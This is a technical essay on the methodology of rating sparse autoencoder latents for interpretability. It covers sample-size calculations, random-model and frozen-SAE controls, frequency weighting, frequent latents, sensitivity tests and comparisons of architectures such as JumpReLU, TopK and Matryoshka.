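A study testing whether JumpReLU and ReLU dictionaries differ by 5 points in their share of clear latents should be able to detect that gap if it exists and to show equivalence if there is no gap. The calculation below again assumes that 70% of latents are clear, and uses a two-sided 5% test for a difference and 80% power throughout.

| Requirement, added one at a time | Latents per architecture |
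| --- | --- |
| Detect a 5-point difference with perfect raters and independent latents | 1,320 |
| Allow for rater errors of 10% each way | 2,200 |
| Be able to show equivalence if there is no difference | 2,400 |
| Allow for clustering, with 90 dictionaries per architecture and ρ = .01 | 3,240 |

The 90 dictionaries could cover three sites and three layers, with ten training runs for each combination, and raters would judge 36 latents from each dictionary. The cautious $\rho$ of .01 allows for occasional failed runs and for human ratings that vary more between runs than automated scores do. The repeated runs are essential because with only one run per combination, each architecture would have nine dictionaries, and the same 3,240 latents would be equivalent to only about 700 independent ones.

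Both architectures would need the same width, training data, L0 and tuning effort. Each rater would judge the same number of latents from each architecture at every site and layer. Before anyone rated a latent, the researchers would set the equivalence margin at 4 points in the ratings, because these error rates would shrink a true 5-point gap to 4 points. Matching would probably reduce the required sample somewhat, but the calculation ignores that reduction to be conservative.

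To measure the error rates instead of assuming them, a second person could rate 10% of the latents using fresh examples, bringing the total to about 7,130 ratings. Neither existing study reports how long a rating took. At an assumed three minutes each, the work would take about 360 hours, or 36 hours for each of ten raters. At two minutes it would take about 240 hours, and at five minutes about 590. At three minutes each, the JumpReLU study's 405 ratings would have taken about 20 hours.

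Training the dictionaries would be the easier part. Chanin's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, trained on 300 million tokens, took about three hours each on a single H100 GPU. At that rate, all 180 would take about 540 GPU-hours.

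## Do ratings separate dictionaries that ought to differ?

Human raters easily separate SAE latents from a model's raw neurons. Automated ratings are less dependable, and in some tests they barely separate ordinary dictionaries from ones that use random numbers in place of some learned values. A larger study would measure a difference in ratings more precisely, but it wouldn't show that the ratings reflect what researchers care about.

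A control comparison tests a rating on cases already known to differ widely in interpretability. If the rating gives them similar scores, then similar scores for TopK and JumpReLU are little evidence that the two are equally interpretable. If it separates them, it responds to something relevant, but it may still be too coarse to rank architectures that are close in interpretability.

Raters judge how easy something is to understand, and latents and neurons differ in this. The other control case compares trained and random language models, which differ in how much they have learned. A rating could miss that difference and still measure readability accurately.

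### Latents against neurons

In Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model, co-author Adam Jermyn scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one and scored it out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the effects on the model's output fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. The later Yes/Maybe/No ratings did not cover a latent's effects.

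The team divided each latent's or neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from them to include weak activations. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. A score of 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis, and the team considered a latent quite interpretable if it scored above 8.

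The blinding was probably imperfect, since raters could guess that a page of unrelated passages came from a neuron. The team also left out 292 latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million, almost none of which are interpretable. But these were only about 7% of the latents that ever fired, so including them would not have brought the median of 12 close to 0.

A later study of image models, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), compared TopK latents with neurons. The researchers sampled 640 visualisations per layer from the two and rated them blind, scoring "Yes" as 1, "Maybe" as 0.5 and "No" as 0. They then repeated the exercise with 16 non-experts in the field, who had less at stake. Both groups rated latents significantly higher than neurons in every layer.

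People can therefore detect a large difference in readability. In the one-layer model, latents and neurons differed by 12 points out of 14, or 86% of the scale. Gated and ReLU dictionaries differed by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, or 6.5%. The scales measure different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but switching architecture clearly matters far less than switching from neurons to latents.

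This control doesn't show whether ratings can rank two good dictionaries. Neurons score at the bottom of the scale and most latents score near the top, where there may be little room to register an improvement.

### An SAE with random weights

In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used automated ratings to score a random dictionary, which was a JumpReLU SAE for layer 20 of the residual stream left at its initial random weights. Each latent measures the model's activation along a random direction and ignores low values. The random dictionary's correlation scores were markedly worse than those of the trained dictionaries, but still averaged clearly above zero.

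A random latent can be partly predictable because the model represents the same word in similar ways each time it occurs. A random direction happens to point towards some words and away from others, so the latent fires fairly consistently on an arbitrary collection of words. The test also made it easier for such latents to score well, because Gemini Flash could list words from the passages it would be tested on.

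Gated, TopK and JumpReLU scored close to one another on this measure and far above the random dictionary. The large gap suggests the score could have revealed a severe loss of readability in any of the three, which makes their similarity more informative. The comparison is slightly uneven because the random dictionary came from one place in the model, while the architecture averages pooled results from nine.

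The human raters in the same study saw no latents from a random dictionary, so we don't know how often they would have answered "Yes" for such latents.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

A different control is to train the SAE normally, but on a randomised language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on several versions of the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

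| Version of the model | How it was made |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Re-randomised | Every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before any training |
| Noise control | The trained model, with a new random vector in place of each token every time it occurs |

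One hundred latents from each dictionary were scored by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smaller models.

The overlapping scores rule out a large, consistent advantage for the trained model but, as in the human studies, they don't rule out a small difference. If fuzzing scores vary between latents about as much as detection scores do, with a standard deviation of .13, a comparison at one layer had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about .05 or more.

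The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over the vocabulary. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The average rating didn't reflect this difference because a latent that fires on a single word is very easy to explain.

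### Why random models give readable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the readable structure is already in the text. Suppose each token's starting vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse list $z$ the same. An SAE trained on $Wx$ can still learn a latent for each entry of $z$, even though $W$ is untrained.

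Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments a random two-layer network made even unstructured input look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. In their noise control, where a word had no consistent vector, the scores fell to about chance, which suggests that added sparsity isn't enough to make latents readable.

They also point to earlier work on chess transcripts, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be sparse in the input, so a random network has less existing structure to pass on from its input.

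On this account the ratings are accurate, because a latent that fires on "the" is interpretable even in a random network. A high average rating is therefore not evidence that the dictionary has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues draw this conclusion too, but say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They built three baselines:

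- The Frozen Decoder keeps the dictionary's directions at their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of .8 with its random start.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's directions random and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini scored 200 latents per dictionary by detection, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per latent, so guessing would score .50. The headline scores were .87 for a baseline and .90 for a fully trained SAE. In the BatchTopK comparison on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the baseline scored .88 and the trained SAE .90.

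These near-ties come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is far less random than the word "frozen" suggests because its constraint leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction can keep a similarity of .8 with its start and still reach a similarity of .6 with any direction at right angles to that start, since .8² + .6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about .02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about .1 with a given target.

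Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a similarity of .8 or more to a given concept's direction. The baseline therefore can't represent arbitrary concepts exactly, but it could still represent them roughly. Tightening the limit to .95 reduces the reachable similarity from .6 to about .3, yet scores for probing and causal editing fell only slightly. Probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, and causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact about a subject without changing others. The team didn't repeat the interpretability ratings at the tighter limit.

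A second reason freezing the decoder has little effect on a rating is that the judge sees only which passages activate a latent, and the encoder determines those. Both decoder baselines randomise the decoder, which the judge never sees directly, but leave the encoder free to learn.

The Frozen Encoder does randomise what the judge sees, and its ratings were much lower. Only about 30% of its latents scored above .70, whereas the fully trained dictionary averaged .90. Some random latents are still readable, probably because a learned threshold can restrict a random direction to the few words or contexts that match it best.

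The baselines also did well on different tests. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents per token.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | .85 | .72 | .72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | .79 | .66 | .73 |
| Frozen Decoder | .57 | .69 | .55 |
| Frozen Encoder | .48 | .64 | .64 |

The paper's abstract reports baselines that nearly match a trained SAE on interpretability, probing and editing, but no single baseline achieved both the probing and editing figures. The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

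The automated ratings also came from a single training run. If scores vary between latents by about .13, the standard error of the difference between two dictionaries is .013. A gap of .02 could easily be due to chance, but a gap of .03 probably isn't. The study shows that a heavily constrained dictionary can come close to a trained one in average rating, but it doesn't show that they are equal.

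### Would people do better?

Both sets of near-ties came from language-model judges, so they don't directly show that human raters would fail to tell the dictionaries apart. The best human evidence is informal. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model, trained an SAE on the result and browsed its latents. Many fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the team couldn't make much sense of these.

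People can evidently recognise some latents from a random model as meaningless. But a rater answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" would probably say "Yes" to a latent for "file", so the average rating would depend on how many single-token latents there are. The transcoder study by Dunefsky and colleagues would have been better suited to showing the difference, because it counted these latents separately.

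People would also be unlikely to give very different scores if they did the judge's task. Jin and colleagues' annotators almost always made the same predictions as GPT-5-mini, and when the team rescored every method with the larger GPT-5, the correlations between the two models' scores were all above .81. But all of those latents came from trained dictionaries on a trained model, so the agreement may not extend to random ones.

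The JumpReLU study could have added 25 random latents to test directly whether human raters distinguish them from trained ones. At three minutes per rating, this would have taken a little over an hour. If 70% of trained latents and 40% of random ones would receive a "Yes", the study would have had about an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

### Do other metrics pass the same check?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained SAEs with two controls, an untrained TopK SAE and purely random activations, on several metrics for image models. The images showed birds and everyday scenes.

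| Metric | What it measures | Did it separate trained from untrained? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MS | Whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another | Barely, on either dataset |
| FMS | How well latents predict labelled attributes | On everyday scenes but not on birds |
| CKNNA | Whether images that were close together before encoding remain close | No, the untrained SAE scored higher |
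| MATCHScore | How well up to three latents together match an attribute labelled by people | Yes |
| TAPAScore | Whether those latents respond when the attribute changes | Yes, with untrained SAEs near zero |

The failure of MS suggests that human ratings could fail too, because much of a rater's work with a dashboard is checking whether the top examples resemble one another. But MS and FMS weren't designed to score whole dictionaries, so averaging them over all latents may not be a fair test of them.

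TAPAScore uses pairs of generated images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a spotted breast. The score is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. An untrained latent may match "spotted" by coincidence in one set of images, but there is no reason to expect it to respond when only the spots change.

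MATCHScore is more easily inflated by chance matches. A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so even an untrained dictionary scores higher as its size increases. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained score before comparing dictionaries, and automated rating studies could do the same.

Two metrics can both pass the check and still disagree about architectures. On the bird images, TopK had the best MATCHScore among large dictionaries, but its TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply, while JumpReLU's stayed roughly level. The researchers proposed both metrics that passed, and no human raters took part, so the study doesn't show which metric better predicts what people find interpretable.

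### Comparing the two gaps

A difference between architectures is easier to interpret beside the difference between a trained dictionary and a random one on the same score:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{architecture A} - \text{architecture B}}{\text{trained average} - \text{random baseline}}$$

Suppose two architectures score .74 and .72. The gap between them is 6% of the distance from a random baseline to their average if the baseline scores .40, and two-thirds of that distance if it scores .70. In the second case, the score may be poor at measuring what training adds, so the larger fraction doesn't mean that the first architecture is much better than the second.

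The simulation scores in the JumpReLU study are the clearest example of a small relative gap. They support the view that Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents are about equally easy to explain, at least to a language model. For the fuzzing scores from the largest Pythia model, the denominator is close to zero, so a tie between two architectures would be almost no evidence about which had better captured what the model learned.

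Dividing one gap by another makes sense only if both come from the same test. Dividing the .003 gain from Jin and colleagues' penalty by the Soft-Frozen Decoder's shortfall of .02 to .03 would be a mistake, because the two studies used different judges and different mixes of passages.

Reconstruction fidelity can't replace a missing control, because architectures with similar fidelity can still differ greatly. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four architectures on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to the real language model, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

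Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new architecture and reporting the gap on each metric separately. The Frozen Encoder is the most useful for ratings because it randomises the activations that raters see. None of the human comparisons of architectures included a baseline of this kind, so the small differences they found can't be compared with the gap in ratings between trained and random dictionaries.

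## Can an average rating hide a difference between architectures?

At least one new training method made latents so much harder to interpret that its developers noticed without a formal study. They traced this to latents that were active very often. In the TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries that people later rated, such latents were so rare that a random sample would almost certainly have missed them.

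### The tanh penalty

In February 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described an attempt to avoid shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty on each latent's activation $f$ with a different function:

$$S(f) = \frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf), \qquad \text{with slope } \frac{A}{\cosh^2(Bf)}$$

At $f = 0$ the slope is $A$, so training pushes a barely active latent toward zero as hard as an L1 penalty of strength $A$ would. At $f = 2/B$ the slope is only 7% of $A$, so training barely shrinks activations beyond that point.

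The tanh dictionaries had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered than L1 dictionaries, often by a wide margin, but their latents were "much harder to interpret". They contained many more high-frequency latents, and the most frequent ones were active on over 10% of tokens. The team tried a wide range of values for $A$ and $B$ and several small changes to the architecture, but could not fix the problem. One theory was that an L1 penalty keeps latents from becoming frequent by penalising their strong activations. If the simplest form of this theory were right, a large enough tanh penalty would have eliminated the frequent latents, but it didn't.

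By August 2024, tanh dictionaries had about as many high-frequency latents as other SAE variants, and these latents were about as interpretable as those in the other variants. Anthropic's best guess was that changes to its general training recipe had helped fix the problem, but the team did not test which change was responsible.

The February report gives no ratings, so we don't know how much worse the latents became. Still, it shows that an SAE can improve on both sparsity and fidelity while its latents get worse. The training recipe also mattered, since the same penalty looked like a failure in February and an ordinary variant in August.

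### How often would a random sample include a frequent latent?

In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that at equal fidelity, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had more high-frequency latents (those active on over 10% of tokens) than Gated dictionaries did. JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. The pattern was similar at equal sparsity. With L0 around 70, TopK and JumpReLU each had a small, separate cluster of very frequent latents. Gated had no such cluster, but it had more latents active on 1% to 10% of tokens.

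The team found that the very frequent JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable, though less so in sparser dictionaries. This is a difference between architectures, but it could hardly have affected the human ratings. Even in the least sparse dictionaries, fewer than 0.06% of latents were active on over 10% of tokens, or at most about 79 out of 131,072. A random sample of 135 latents, the number rated for each architecture, would contain on average

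$$135 \times 0.0006 \approx 0.08$$

such latents. The chance of getting even one is about 8%. The real chance was probably lower, because the sample also included sparser dictionaries, which have fewer frequent latents.

Frequent latents matter far more than their number suggests. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, then L0 is simply the sum of these frequencies:

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i$$

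A latent active on 30% of tokens therefore adds 0.3 to L0, as much as 300 latents each active on one token in a thousand. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes frequent latents as typically active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In a dictionary with an L0 of 100 and 79 frequent latents, the frequent latents would account for the following shares of L0.

| Average frequency of the 79 latents | Contribution to L0 | Share of all activations |
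| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.9 | 8% |
| 20% | 15.8 | 16% |
| 30% | 23.7 | 24% |
| 50% | 39.5 | 40% |

So about one latent in 1,700 could account for 8% to 40% of the activations a researcher sees when checking which latents are active on a piece of text.

### Weighting scores by frequency

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommended reporting a frequency-weighted average alongside the usual one. If latent $i$ has interpretability score $s_i$ and the dictionary has $M$ latents, the two averages are

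$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The uniform average estimates the clarity of a randomly chosen latent, while the weighted average estimates the clarity of the latent behind a randomly chosen activation.

A uniform average over latents can differ greatly from an average weighted by how often each latent is active. Suppose two dictionaries each have 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100, and their ordinary latents score .75 on average. In one of them, 79 latents are active on 30% of tokens and score .25. (The scores are invented.) These frequent latents lower its uniform average by only .0003, but they lower its weighted average by .12, from .75 to .63.

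A human study could use the same weighting by choosing random tokens and rating one random active latent for each. In this example, about 32 of 135 ratings would go to the frequent latents, compared with almost none under uniform sampling. The study might still miss the difference. If raters answered "Yes" for 70% of ordinary latents and 20% of frequent ones, the weighted share of "Yes" answers would fall by 12 percentage points, but the minimum detectable difference with 135 ratings per architecture is about 16.

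Smith and colleagues also changed the JumpReLU penalty to discourage frequent latents. The standard penalty depends only on the sum of the frequencies, so it treats one latent active on 40% of tokens the same as 40 latents active on 1% each. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

$$S = \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0 = .1$, the penalty is .4 × 5 = 2.0 for the single frequent latent and .4 × 1.1 = .44 for the 40 rarer ones together.

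The team tested this on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary. The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but compared well with TopK and Gated.

The weighting of the average evidently affected which architecture had the best automated interpretability scores. Uniform averages showed no clear pattern, although Gated and TopK did slightly better than either version of JumpReLU. Under frequency weighting, JumpReLU with the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, and Gated had the best scores at low L0. Smith and colleagues show these results in charts and don't give the averages or their uncertainty, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

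Google DeepMind has since used a version of the penalty to train every dictionary in its collection for the Gemma 3 models, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that an aggressive version eliminated every latent active on over 10% of tokens. Among the remaining latents, those active more often still had slightly lower automated scores. The collection also uses a Matryoshka loss, so its dictionaries differ in at least two ways from the JumpReLU dictionaries that people rated in 2024.

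### Are frequent latents a fault?

Splitting one frequent latent into many rarer ones can lower the frequency penalty without making anything clearer. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest it could be happening in Gated dictionaries too. The extra Gated latents with frequencies between 1% and 10% would fit that explanation, but they did not test it.

If the pieces were as unclear as the original, the weighted score would not improve, because together they would account for the same activations. But the pieces could also be easier to label while being further from what the model represents. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that introduced the penalty. The reader argued that frequent latents might together describe something the model really does represent on most tokens, in which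 case splitting them would raise the scores but make the dictionary worse. The researchers replied that this was plausible and that they had offered the penalty as a proof of concept.

There is good evidence that many frequent latents reflect real structure. Sun and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its frequent latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer frequent latents. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the frequent ones still appeared. Something in the activations therefore gives rise to frequent latents, although the tanh case suggests that training affects how many there are.

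Many frequent latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of frequent latent that would be hard to recognise from a page of activating examples:

- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequent latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries were always of this kind. One became more active later in the text and the other was more active earlier. A rater who sees short excerpts would have trouble noticing this.
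- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability that the next token begins with a particular letter. They make up a fifth of the frequent latents at layer 25. The pattern is in what the model predicts next, so the activating text may look random.
- Context-binding latents seem to track whichever topic is currently active, so their meaning changes from one document to another.

Sun and colleagues tested the context-binding latents by artificially activating one latent of a pair while the model wrote a continuation. A language model then judged which latent's activating examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 most responsive pairs, the judge found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. A dashboard that mixes examples from different documents would therefore make such a latent look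 meaningless.

These categories cover less than half of the frequent latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures. Gao and colleagues were less positive about the opposing pairs. The rarer latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable to them, and they suspected a failure of optimisation. A low frequency-weighted score therefore means that many of the activations in a text will be hard to read, but it doesn't show whether the architecture has learned something false.

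### Strong and weak activations

An average can also hide differences within a latent, between its strong and weak activations.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how clarity varies with activation strength using an intruder test. A person sees five short passages, four of which activate the same latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

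The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from TopK dictionaries trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in about 56% of all cases and 73% of those with the strongest activations.

As activations weakened, a language model's accuracy stayed above 75% on the clearest latents but fell more sharply on the others. Rating only the top examples would therefore overstate interpretability most for the less clear latents.

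The meaning of a latent can also change with how strongly it activates. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time. If the latent had only marked whether one concept was present, weak and strong examples would have looked alike, and accuracy would have stayed near the 20% expected from chance.

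All of these latents came from TopK dictionaries, so the results don't show whether another architecture has clearer weak activations. To find out, a study needs to compare weak activations directly. Suppose one architecture is 10 percentage points better on the weakest 30% of its activations and equal elsewhere. Its advantage averaged over the whole range would be only 3 points, and a study of top examples would find no advantage.

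The intruder test also makes disagreement between raters easy to measure. The two researchers' scores had a correlation of .87 across 40 latents, with three to five questions for each latent.

### Texts that should activate a latent but don't

If a watermelon latent is active on half of the mentions of watermelon, every example on its page will still be about watermelon, so a rater will reasonably answer "Yes".

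Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it for new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a vague description can't lower the score.

A low score could still mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared 102 passages with real activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 passages that had activated it. They rated all 16 passages written for unrelated latents as weakly related or unrelated.

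The annotators could recognise a bad match, and they judged only one of the 62 failed passages unrelated. Because there were so few real examples, the 95% interval for the difference between 79% and 83% runs from about 22 points worse to 14 points better for the generated passages. The generated passages could therefore be noticeably poorer than the real ones, but poor imitation is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

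Sensitivity was only weakly correlated (.24) with automated interpretability scores in a JumpReLU dictionary with a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least .9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer.

Tian and colleagues then compared the seven *SAEBench* architectures at a width of about 65,000 latents. The results were too noisy to rank them all, but ReLU consistently had low sensitivity, with the lowest on Gemma 2 2B and among the lowest on Pythia-160M. This fits ReLU's high absorption on the same benchmark, since absorption is one cause of low sensitivity.

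So the newer architectures may have an advantage over ReLU that ratings of activating examples can't detect. The evidence is tentative, though, because the comparison leaves out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that rarely activate and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. On Gemma 2 2B, the second filter removed 25% of latents for P-annealing, 35% for ReLU and 50% for Matryoshka. If the excluded latents differ in sensitivity from the rest, the filter could change the ranking.

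Width had a clearer effect on sensitivity. In Google's Gemma Scope collection, average sensitivity fell from .92–.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to .85–.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven *SAEBench* architectures, including Matryoshka, which was designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries. Automated interpretability scores generally rise with width, so a study that relied on them alone would miss this decline.

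### Mixing sparsity levels

The JumpReLU study pools its human ratings over three levels of L0 and its automated scores over five or six. This pooling can hide a real difference if one architecture is better when sparse and worse when dense. The invented example below uses the share of latents rated "Yes".

| L0 | Architecture A | Architecture B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80% | 70% |
| 75 | 70% | 70% |
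| 150 | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

A is the better choice for someone who needs a sparse dictionary, but the averages make the choice look unimportant. The frequency-weighted scores from Smith and colleagues hint at a similar pattern. Scores fell as L0 rose for nearly every kind of dictionary, but with the new JumpReLU penalty they began to rise again at high L0, which the team could not explain.

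Averaging across sparsity levels can also create a difference between architectures when there is none at any level. Suppose architectures A and B would both receive 80% "Yes" ratings for sparse dictionaries, 70% for medium and 60% for dense. If a study used three sparse dictionaries, two medium and one dense for A, but one sparse, two medium and three dense for B, A would average 73% and B 67%. The human study largely avoided this by using the same number of dictionaries at each level for every architecture.

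This matters more if L0 strongly affects the ratings, and the evidence on that is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found no significant effect of L0 on automated scores in Gemma Scope 2, where the frequency penalty had removed the most frequent latents. Weighted scores fall as L0 rises, but sensitivity rises slightly with L0 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. An architecture whose dictionaries happened to be less sparse could therefore look worse on weighted scores and better on sensitivity.

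The same problem arises with any grouping, such as the three sites in the Gated study, where only the MLP outputs showed a clear advantage. Publishing the JumpReLU study's human ratings separately for each L0 would help, but only a very large reversal would be detectable. With 45 ratings per architecture at each L0, and about 70% of answers "Yes", the gap between two architectures would have to change by about 38 percentage points between L0 20 and L0 150 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would have about a 31% chance of detecting the 20-point change in the invented example above.

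## Should ratings decide which architecture to use?

Ratings are useful for rejecting an architecture that makes latents clearly worse, but poor for choosing among several good ones. The newer architectures' ratings differ too little for existing studies to rank them, and a dictionary with higher ratings is only slightly more likely to be better for another purpose, such as steering a model. Other tests separate the architectures more clearly, mostly in favour of Matryoshka SAEs, but they have weaknesses too.

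### Ratings as a veto

A researcher who uses ratings only to rule out architectures needs to know whether a new one has made latents clearly worse. If it hasn't, the researcher can choose on other grounds. Ranking several good architectures by how clear their latents are takes far more data. Detecting a 20-point fall in "Yes" ratings takes about 80 latents per architecture, while detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,320.

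The Gated and JumpReLU papers both used human ratings only to check that the new architecture didn't make latents less interpretable. The Gated paper concluded only that its latents were at least comparable to ReLU ones, and based its argument for the architecture on fidelity at equal training compute.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues are more explicit about their reasons for favoring JumpReLU. They cite its fidelity, its similar ratings to TopK and Gated, and its more efficient training, which needs no auxiliary loss and doesn't have to find the largest scores on each token. For these reasons they call it a "mild improvement" over existing methods. The similar ratings removed a possible objection to JumpReLU but weren't a reason to prefer it. The team also say it is unclear how well their human or automated ratings reflect what makes an SAE useful.

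A veto based on ratings can still miss small losses in interpretability. In the JumpReLU study, even identical shares of "Yes" ratings couldn't have ruled out a loss of up to about 9 percentage points. If researchers compare each new architecture only with the previous one, such losses can add up. Three successive losses of 4 points would probably all pass, but they would total 12. Including the same ReLU baseline in every study would guard against this, but the JumpReLU study didn't include one.

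### Fidelity can favour the wrong dictionary

If ratings are used only to rule out architectures, the final choice often depends on fidelity, which can favor an incorrect dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) with artificial activations built from 50 known directions, of which 11 are active on average. They constructed the correct dictionary by hand and compared it with a trained one, allowing each only five active latents. The trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one.

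The trained dictionary did better by mixing concepts. When 11 concepts are present and only five latents can be active, a latent can account for more of the activation if it includes parts of other concepts that often occur with its own. Mixing also happens with concepts that rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter.

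With only one or two active latents, the trained dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, so researchers choosing from a chart of fidelity against sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 to its true value of 11 removed the problem, but nobody knows the true value for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. They collected no ratings, so whether raters would notice the mixing is untested.

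### What separates architectures when ratings don't

*SAEBench* includes six measures besides fidelity and automated interpretability. Four of them test disentanglement, meaning whether separate concepts have separate latents. The results below are for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, stays active when a more specific latent could replace it | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
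| Spurious correlation removal | Whether turning off a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a classifier | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether turning off the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, but not others, such as its language | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
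| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept, such as a profession | Matryoshka best or close to it, with all scores in a narrow range |
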